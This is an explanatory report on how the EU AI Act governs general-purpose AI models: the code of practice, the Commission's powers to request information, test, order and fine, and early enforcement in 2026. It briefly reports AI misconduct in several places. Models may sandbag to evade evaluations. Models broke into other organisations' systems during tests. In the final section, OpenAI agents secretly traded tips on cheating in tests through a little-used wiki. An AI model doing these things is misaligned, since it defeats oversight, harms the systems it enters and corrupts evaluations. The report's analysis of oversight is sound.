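Sources disagree about the code's legal effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it provides a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities would presume a company following the code complies with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that only harmonised standards, technical standards that European bodies draw up at the Commission's request, have this effect.

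The wording of the Act supports the second view. Article 53(4) lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but it reserves the presumption for harmonised standards. The code (European Commission, 2025) also says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The US company could therefore follow every measure in the code and still lose in court if the judges decided Article 55 required more.

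The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. If the Commission accused a company that had followed the code faithfully of non-compliance, it would have to explain why its own assessment was wrong. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

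A company that does not sign the code must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means" and explain why they are adequate, which the Commission then assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, so a non-signatory will probably have to study the code closely anyway. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access.

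According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the code also reduces the administrative burden and increases legal certainty. Signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the code consistently. A company can sign before it has a model on the market, so the US company could join while it is still training its model.

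On the other hand, a signatory to the code accepts duties that the Act does not spell out. Article 55 mentions neither outside evaluators nor a chief risk officer. The code could also become stricter, because the Commission plans to consider a formal update at least every two years. A company with good but unusual methods might prefer to defend them directly, although the code allows some alternatives that achieve equal or better safety.

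Signing the safety chapter looks like the better choice for the US company. It has no earlier systemic-risk model and probably no established methods to keep, so developing its own approach would mean more work and uncertainty. The choice is less clear for the copyright chapter, because a company may have specific legal objections and the duty is much narrower.

### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) reported that the code had 26 early signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

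The number of signatories alone is a poor guide to support. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September, eight of them were gone from the list and one new company had joined, and the Commission gave no reason. None of the eight, which include Lawise and Virtuo Turing, is a major model developer, and some may not have provided a general-purpose model.

Google signed the code despite reservations. According to CryptoRank, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that the Act and the code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe, but that recent changes had improved the code.

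xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties and must show the Commission how it does so.

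Meta refused to sign any part of the code. It said that the code restricted innovation, created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The complaint about scope has some basis, since the code's rules on internal organisation and outside evaluators are much more specific than Article 55. But a company would struggle to assess risks properly if nobody were responsible for them, so the code's drafters could reasonably treat such rules as a way of carrying out the duty. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that stays outside the code has less guidance on what the Commission will accept.

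No Chinese company was among the first signatories, as TechInformed noted, and the September 2026 list does not appear to include one either.

### Where compliance can fail

A company that has a framework can still fail to comply, because the framework may omit important parts of risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses published frameworks against detailed risk management criteria, several of which overlap with the code. For example, it checks whether a framework provides for an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk. It also checks whether a company does further risk modelling when it discovers new risks after launch.

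Many of these criteria concern what a framework includes, so assessors can use them to identify missing commitments but not to check whether a company keeps the ones it has made. If the US company's framework named a chief risk officer, it would meet that criterion even if the officer had no staff and was not told about launches beforehand. The AI Office could discover this by requesting internal records, but outside assessors usually could not.

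METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework and marked which parts come from the code or the Act. It is a useful checklist, but a company that copied it would still have to choose risk tiers for its own models and run the tests.

A company that complies at first can also fall out of compliance later. Suppose the US company gives its model a new tool in September 2027 that lets it run programs on users' computers. If this materially changes what the model can do and undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company has to repeat the full risk assessment and update the model report before it releases the change. If a product team treats the tool as a routine update and skips these steps, the company could breach its commitments within a day.

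The public may see little of this. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive information. Companies also publish their own accounts of compliance, which are helpful, but each company chooses what to include. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

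The AI Office sees much more, but most of its information also comes from the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results independently. The code provides some checks. A company's model report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the office can ask for more samples of a model's outputs. But five random samples from an evaluation with thousands of tasks would usually miss a rare, dangerous behaviour, so the office would need to run its own tests to find one that the company had overlooked or left out.

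## Answering investigations, orders and fines

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, test a model itself, order changes and fine the provider. Articles 91 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act set out these powers and the provider's procedural rights. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 adds the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

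| Power | When the Commission can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To assess a provider's compliance or support the scientific panel's work | The information must be necessary |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks | The AI Office must consult the AI Board first |
| Order measures (Article 93) | To secure compliance, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict or remove a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
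| Impose a fine (Article 101) | When a provider has intentionally or negligently broken the rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the first three powers as a sequence of escalating steps. The Commission will probably follow that sequence in most cases, but it doesn't have to. For example, it could fine a provider based on documents, without testing the model.

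### Requests for information

The Commission can ask providers for the documentation they must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach, as the European Commission's *Article 91* page shows. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, say what information is required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum time for answering. Under the implementing regulation, a provider can request an extension before the deadline but must give reasons.

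Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a company that knows EU competition law, under which companies don't have to answer a "simple request", although the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. Article 101 makes no such exception for simple requests. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer.

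However, a company probably does not have to admit that it broke the law. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but could not force a company to admit an infringement. Under the same principle, the US company would have to hand over its test results but could probably decline to answer a question such as "Why did you break Article 55?"

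### When the AI Office can test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model. It can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

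CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, wanted the implementing regulation to make access to a model a last resort. The Act already comes close to that for compliance checks, because the office must try information requests first. The Act sets no such condition for investigating systemic risks, which makes sense because a provider's documents can't reveal a danger that the provider has missed.

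To get access, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. For the US company's model, the decision could cover:

- use through an API
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- inspecting and changing the state of the system while someone is using the model
- every level of access that the company's own employees have

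The list is not exhaustive. The decision can also set minimum speeds, and the company must ensure that no technical restriction materially impedes the evaluation. If the Commission needed to run 50,000 prompts and the company's API accepted only 100 an hour, the tests would take nearly three weeks, so the company would probably have to lift the limit.

Employee-level access was one of the most disputed points when the Commission consulted on a draft. PPC Land (2026) reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called it an inconsistent standard that depends on each provider. The association preferred access that is "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". CCIA Europe argued that the Commission should normally use an API, because deeper access could expose trade secrets. But Uuk (2026) supported the broad list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation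 on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. He pointed to METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 model, where METR had limited access and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging".

The Commission kept employee-level access but requires it to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is close to what AI & Partners wanted. Uuk has the better argument on access itself, because testers who see only a model's answers may not notice that it is performing below its ability. Industry's concern about theft is also reasonable, since every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. The Commission could meet both concerns by examining the weights on the company's own servers.

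Uuk also asked for an explicit right to test models with and without their safeguards. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards, but employee-level access should include them if the US company's own safety testers use them.

### Turning off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could see which dangerous abilities the testers were looking for and adjust the model before they finished.

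CCIA Europe objected that logs help detect intruders and that Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity. It suggested controlled test environments where logging continues and confidentiality is guaranteed. Uuk welcomed the power as proportionate, arguing that providers could otherwise adapt their models to the tests.

Both sides describe real risks, and the necessity condition allows a compromise. The US company could offer a separate environment that records who connects and how much data leaves, but not what the testers ask. If that protected the evaluation well enough, the Commission would find it hard to justify switching off the remaining logs.

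### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A Commission official said the AI Office's safety team had 38 workers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A team of that size could hardly examine many leading models in depth at the same time, so the Commission probably needs the outside experts.

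The Commission normally selects experts for evaluations through a call for expressions of interest and can keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. CCIA Europe objected that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. A panel member who pressed for a qualified alert and then evaluates the same model may still have a conflict of interest.

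Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as earlier appointments as an evaluator. It must also consider contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. For example, if an expert had worked for one of the US company's competitors eight months earlier, the Commission would have to take that into account but could still appoint them.

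Uuk considered the draft's independence rules weak compared with those of the European Medicines Agency, which looks back three years, and the European Food Safety Authority, which looks back five. But he accepted that very strict rules could leave too few qualified people. He proposed treating past ties leniently until August 2028 and applying stricter rules afterwards, with a 12-month ban on joining a provider after an appointment. The Commission adopted neither the timetable nor the ban, but it required experts to declare their interests.

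A provider can raise reasoned concerns about an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if the expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

### Orders to change or remove a model

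The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure. The Commission may request that a provider:

- take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by completing its technical documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply, so these measures are orders in practice.

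The list does not include a general power to order compliance with the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. If the US company had weak security, the Commission could fine it but would normally need an evaluation before ordering safeguards. The list sets no such condition for withdrawing a model. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, and a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough.

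The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. For a model offered through an API, withdrawal would presumably mean ending access from the EU. Recall is much harder if the weights are public, because the provider can't retrieve copies from other people's computers. The provider could stop distributing the model and warn users, but existing copies would keep working.

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned this power in public after incidents involving AI agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports him saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies that build on a model to design their software so that they can easily switch to another. That advice applies to the Spanish firm in the running example,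 because its recruitment tool could stop working if the Commission ordered the US company to withdraw its model, even though the Spanish firm had done nothing wrong.

### How dialogue can lead to binding commitments

The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or measures, but the provider cannot insist on one. Before an evaluation, the office can use the dialogue to ask about the provider's internal tests and safeguards, and the answers may make access unnecessary.

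In a dialogue about measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, in which companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

Suppose tests suggest that the US company's model is better at carrying out cyberattacks than the company claimed in its model report. The company could offer to restrict the model's hacking abilities to verified security professionals and have outside experts test the restriction every three months. If the Commission accepted the offer, the company would avoid an order and could design a solution that suits its product, but it could no longer change that solution freely.

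Article 93 lets the Commission make a provider's commitments binding only for systemic-risk models. The provider of another model can promise to correct its documentation, but the Commission cannot use Article 93 to make that promise binding.

The consequences of breaking a commitment are less clear. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a case it has closed. But Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93" and does not mention commitments. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly allows fines for breaching binding commitments. A provider could argue that the Commission never requested the measures the provider had offered. The Commission could avoid that argument by fining the provider for the underlying breach of Article 55, if it could prove one.

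### The right to be heard and urgent measures

Article 94, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it and by when. The Commission must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before it acts.

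In urgent cases, the Commission can act first. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

AI & Partners complained that providers could not contest the terms of access before complying. Article 94 probably addresses part of this complaint, because Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order", and a demand for access takes the form of a decision. The US company could therefore argue that it has 10 working days to comment on the terms.

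The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a fine case. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

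CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete this power. It argued that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. Uuk strongly supported the power because failures in one model can spread quickly to the many products built on it. He also wanted the Commission to be able to use it after opening a case as well as before, and to confirm that it covers models already on sale. The Commission made none of these changes.

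The industry's legal argument is serious. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on procedural safeguards in fine cases, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission's best reply would be that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and Article 94 already lets it act before a hearing, so the regulation adds little. But if that is right, the Commission could rely on those articles directly, which would be safer in court.

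CCIA Europe also objected that the draft gave providers no right to be heard on interim measures, but this objection is weaker because Article 94 still applies. A better criticism is that the regulation does not limit how long an interim measure can last. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to set a period, which it can renew only if necessary.

### What the Commission can fine and how much

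The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine. The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or answered incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

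The maximum fine for each of the four is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million.

| Yearly worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion (the US company) | €60 million | €60 million |
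| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failing to answer a request or refusing access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. The figures probably come from Article 99, which sets them for giving misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies. A company that relied on them would underestimate its maximum fine by at least half. For the US company, 1% of turnover is €20 million, a third of the real maximum.

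Article 99 limits fines on small companies to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 gives them no such protection. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million, three quarters of its annual turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a fine near that size would be hard to justify for a minor breach.

Two uncertainties matter more to large companies. Article 101 does not specify which year the "preceding" one is. In competition law, it is the year before the decision, and if the same applies here, a fast-growing company's maximum fine rises while the case continues. If the US company's turnover grew to €5 billion, its maximum would be €150 million. The article also refers to the provider's turnover without mentioning the rest of its corporate group, so a subsidiary of a much larger company could expect a dispute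 over whether its parent's turnover counted.

The Commission sets the amount of a fine by considering the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must also take into account binding commitments and commitments under the code of practice. The fine must be effective, proportionate, appropriate and dissuasive. Article 101 provides no starting percentage or formula, so nobody can calculate a likely fine from the text alone.

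A company that answers a routine request three days late should face a small fine, if any. Hiding a dangerous test result for a year would be much more serious. Signing the code should help a company that followed it, but could count against one that ignored it, because that company could hardly argue that it did not know what the Commission expected.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which typically grow with each day that a company fails to comply. But it does not specify when the Commission can impose them or how high they can be. Uuk asked the Commission to specify both, as the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act do for their own penalties. The final implementing regulation still mentions these payments only in its rules on limitation periods. Without clearer rules, the Commission would take a considerable legal risk by imposing them, so it has less leverage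 over a company that keeps refusing access.

### How a fine case proceeds

The Commission can investigate before it formally opens a case, so a company may already have answered several requests when the case opens. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it hears any downstream provider whose complaint started the case, then closes the case by decision.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, measures prove ineffective, the company breaks binding commitments, the decision to close it was based on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. CCIA Europe wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence, but the Commission's examples are broader and not exhaustive.

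Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, which set out the case against it in writing. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. If the US company receives preliminary findings on Monday 2 October 2028, the period starts on the next working day, so the earliest deadline is Monday 23 October. The company can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

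The reply is limited to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The company could attach its test logs, but it could not move 30 pages of legal argument into an annex. CCIA Europe asked for exceptions in complex cases, but the final text contains none. Fifty pages should be enough for most disputes about documents, but could be tight if the Commission alleged several separate failures in how a company assessed a model's risks.

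The company must write its reply in an official EU language, translate evidence that is in any other language, and prove that whoever sends the reply is authorised to act for it. After considering the reply, the Commission can drop the case or adopt a decision. The EU courts can review any fine.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider as of early December 2026, though this does not mean it won't. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases quickly under the Digital Services Act but imposed no fines in those early cases during the first year.

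### Seeing the evidence

Once the company has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed.

The company's outside advisers can see much more. It may name a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts, none of whom may be its employees. They receive the documents on the file without redactions, either electronically or at the Commission's premises, and may not disclose the contents to the company. If an adviser joins the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, they must promptly inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

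This arrangement matters if the case depends on comparisons between companies. Suppose the Commission argues that the US company's safeguards are weaker than a rival's, and the file includes the rival's internal test results. The US company's outside experts could check the comparison, but its own engineers, who know the model best, could not see the rival's figures. The experts would have one week after getting access to ask for a version the engineers could read.

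In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold documents even from outside advisers if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to the defence. There is also no right to see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities, although the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

CCIA Europe was worried about companies whose secrets are in another party's file. If the Commission decides it may disclose information a company calls confidential, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company. A week is short for a company with hundreds of documents to check, and the Commission did not extend it after the consultation. Companies can reduce the problem by marking secrets clearly when they first submit documents.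 If a company does not mark or explain its secrets when asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

### How long the Commission has

The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct. If the company continues or repeats it, the five years start when the conduct stops.

The five-year period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information or access, inviting the provider to a structured dialogue or opening a case. The total is normally at most ten years, but it can be longer because the period is suspended while a court considers the Commission's decision.

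If the US company gave a misleading answer on 1 February 2028 and the Commission treated it as a single act, the Commission would have until about 1 February 2033 to impose a fine. If the Commission sent another request about the matter on 1 March 2030, the deadline would move to about 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend it again, but not beyond about 1 February 2038 unless there was a court case.

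CCIA Europe wanted these steps to pause the period instead of restarting it, while Uuk supported the rules as consistent with other EU laws. The Commission has a reasonable argument for restarting it, because technical investigations can take years. But after ten years, a company may have retired the model and lost the staff who built it. Companies should therefore keep test records and internal correspondence for longer than the five-year minimum that the code sets for incident records.

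The Commission has another five years to collect a fine once the decision is final. Steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

### How the rules changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted on the draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Summaries of the draft are still online, including Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and some of their details are now out of date:

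| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Logging of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it |
| Objections to an expert | No formal procedure | Provider can submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
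| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By decision, with examples of possible reasons |
| Sharing real-time data | Commission defines the method | Commission may first invite the provider to propose other methods |

Most of these changes help the provider, but only modestly. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases. The new minimum is 21 days, halfway between the draft's 14 days and the four weeks requested, and the same minimum applies to complex cases. Removing "at any time" changes little, since the Commission can still reopen a case for reasons other than those listed.

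The Commission adopted Uuk's proposals for declarations of interest and a way to remove compromised experts, but not his proposal to publish summaries of evaluation results. So the public may never learn what an evaluation found, even if it ends without an order or fine.

### The mistakes that cost most

A misleading answer can draw as large a fine as the breach it conceals. Suppose the AI Office asks the US company for all its tests of the model's hacking abilities. The company sends the results of twelve tests but omits a thirteenth, in which the model broke into a simulated corporate network, because the research team had filed it as an experiment. Even if the model's safeguards were adequate, the Commission could fine the company up to €60 million for the incomplete answer, provided it showed that the company had been negligent.

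Under Article 91, the company would remain fully responsible for the answer even if outside lawyers had prepared it. It should have asked each team in writing what tests that team had run, and its answer should have described any gaps. If it finds the missing test later, it should correct the answer at once. The Act does not promise a lower fine for doing so, but the Commission must consider how long the infringement lasted when setting the fine.

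The Commission also acts on such failures under other laws. In a foreign subsidies case, it reached the preliminary view that the online shop Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information and documents (Sorainen, 2026). The requests covered topics such as its IT systems and the management of its EU business.

Refusing access is another expensive mistake, because it can look like an attempt to hide something. A company that considers a demand excessive should propose a specific alternative before the deadline, such as letting the Commission access the weights on the company's own servers. If the Commission insists, the company can challenge the decision in court, but it should not assume that it may withhold access in the meantime.

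Companies can also promise too much in a structured dialogue. If the US company committed to blocking every harmful request, a single failure would put it in breach. The company would be safer committing to measures it controls, such as specified tests, staffing and a deadline for fixing weaknesses, provided the Commission accepts that these reduce the risk enough.

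## How AI companies and EU institutions deal with each other

Much of the contact between AI companies and the European Commission happens outside formal procedures. Before August 2026, the AI Office could not compel model providers to answer its questions, so it relied on meetings, informal requests and what companies chose to disclose. It now has formal powers but still deals informally with the largest developers.

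### Companies' part in writing the code

Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose AI models to take part in drawing up a code of practice. Civil society groups, researchers and downstream providers may "support the process", a formally weaker role. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the 2025 code, and more than 1,000 participants could comment. Model providers also had separate workshops with the experts.

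OpenAI writes in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it contributed to the code and endorsed it, and that rules must be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". It does not specify which passages it influenced. When Google signed the code, it said that recent changes had improved it, which suggests that the drafters made some concessions. But Meta refused to sign because it thought the code still went far beyond the Act.

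Companies also lobby the Commission on other policies that affect AI. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI representatives met advisers to Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, to discuss competition in the AI sector, according to Agence Europe's *OpenAI calls on European Commission to better regulate competition in AI sector*. A company that wants light safety rules may still want strict competition rules, especially if the latter would restrain larger rivals.

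### The cooperative year

Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach in the year before enforcement began as "very cooperative".

Cooperation did little to improve the public summaries of training data. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions. Companies had little reason to hurry, since nobody could fine them yet and they had until August 2027 to bring many of their models into compliance.

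The Commission benefited more from the relationship when safety incidents occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, according to Commission officials, both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". The Commission depended on the companies to report such incidents, however, and later events showed that they did not always do so.

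### How ENISA got access to restricted models

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted to test models with strong hacking abilities. On 11 May 2026, the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its models. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times, according to the Reuters reporter Landauro, but they had not yet discussed access to Anthropic's models.

Pressure on Anthropic grew that month. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the company declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. A spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access to the model, if needed, once its enforcement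 powers began in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits it to selected organisations |
| 11 May | The Commission welcomes OpenAI's offer of access |
| About 1 June | Anthropic offers ENISA access |
| June | A US government directive bars foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables the model worldwide |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the restriction |
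| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and ENISA gets access within about a week |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing both models |

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, but the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of negotiation over the nature and scope of access. ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes, and it did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. It had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's (2026) *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

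ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for testing by agreement with the companies. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access for an evaluation. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore overstates the Act's role when it presents the tests as one of the first examples of the Act working as intended. The Next Web also points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, and that it is unclear what would happen if the agency found a serious problem.

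Voluntary access can be quick, as OpenAI showed in September. But five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the Commission's confirmation that ENISA was testing it, and a model can be out of date by then. The US restriction caused part of that delay. The Commission and ENISA are now working on a standard approach to access, which includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. With an agreed platform, they would not have to negotiate with companies over where to run the models.

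### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information almost certainly on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives that date, and on 26 August Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had already gone out. Other accounts give 29 August, which probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September.

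The Commission has confirmed less about the recipients than some headlines suggest:

| Question | What the Commission or Virkkunen confirmed | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| How many companies? | More than 30, across the world | More than 30 in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak) |
| On what subjects? | Safety and security; copyright and transparency | Extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler) |
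| Which companies? | Some developers of the "most advanced" models, without names | OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, in October) |

Press reports differ on what the figure of 30 covers. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives it as the total for all requests. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, gives it for the copyright questions alone and treats the safety questions separately.

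Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. By mid-September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had received one. Those three companies, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked them.

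In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Her quoted words name neither company. They mention security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, the same subjects she described in August, so she may have been talking about the August requests. Euronews could still be right about the two companies, particularly if the office wrote to them later than to the others.

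Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also describes the EU as "investigating" the two companies, but this does not mean the Commission had opened a case that could end in a fine. AFP describes the August requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. The AI Office asked these companies informally first and used its formal powers when that failed.

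If the office continues to work this way, the invented US company from the running example would be more likely to receive a formal request than a developer that talks to the office every month, because it has no earlier systemic-risk model and probably few contacts in Brussels. The company could reduce that risk by answering informal questions promptly. This is somewhat unfair, because a well-connected company might avoid a legal duty to answer while a newcomer with similar practices does not. But the office has limited staff, and it makes sense to use formal letters where it knows least.

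### OpenAI's incident reports

On 7 September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had used a mostly abandoned German-language wiki to exchange messages, including tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 5 September, after Reuters reported the incident.

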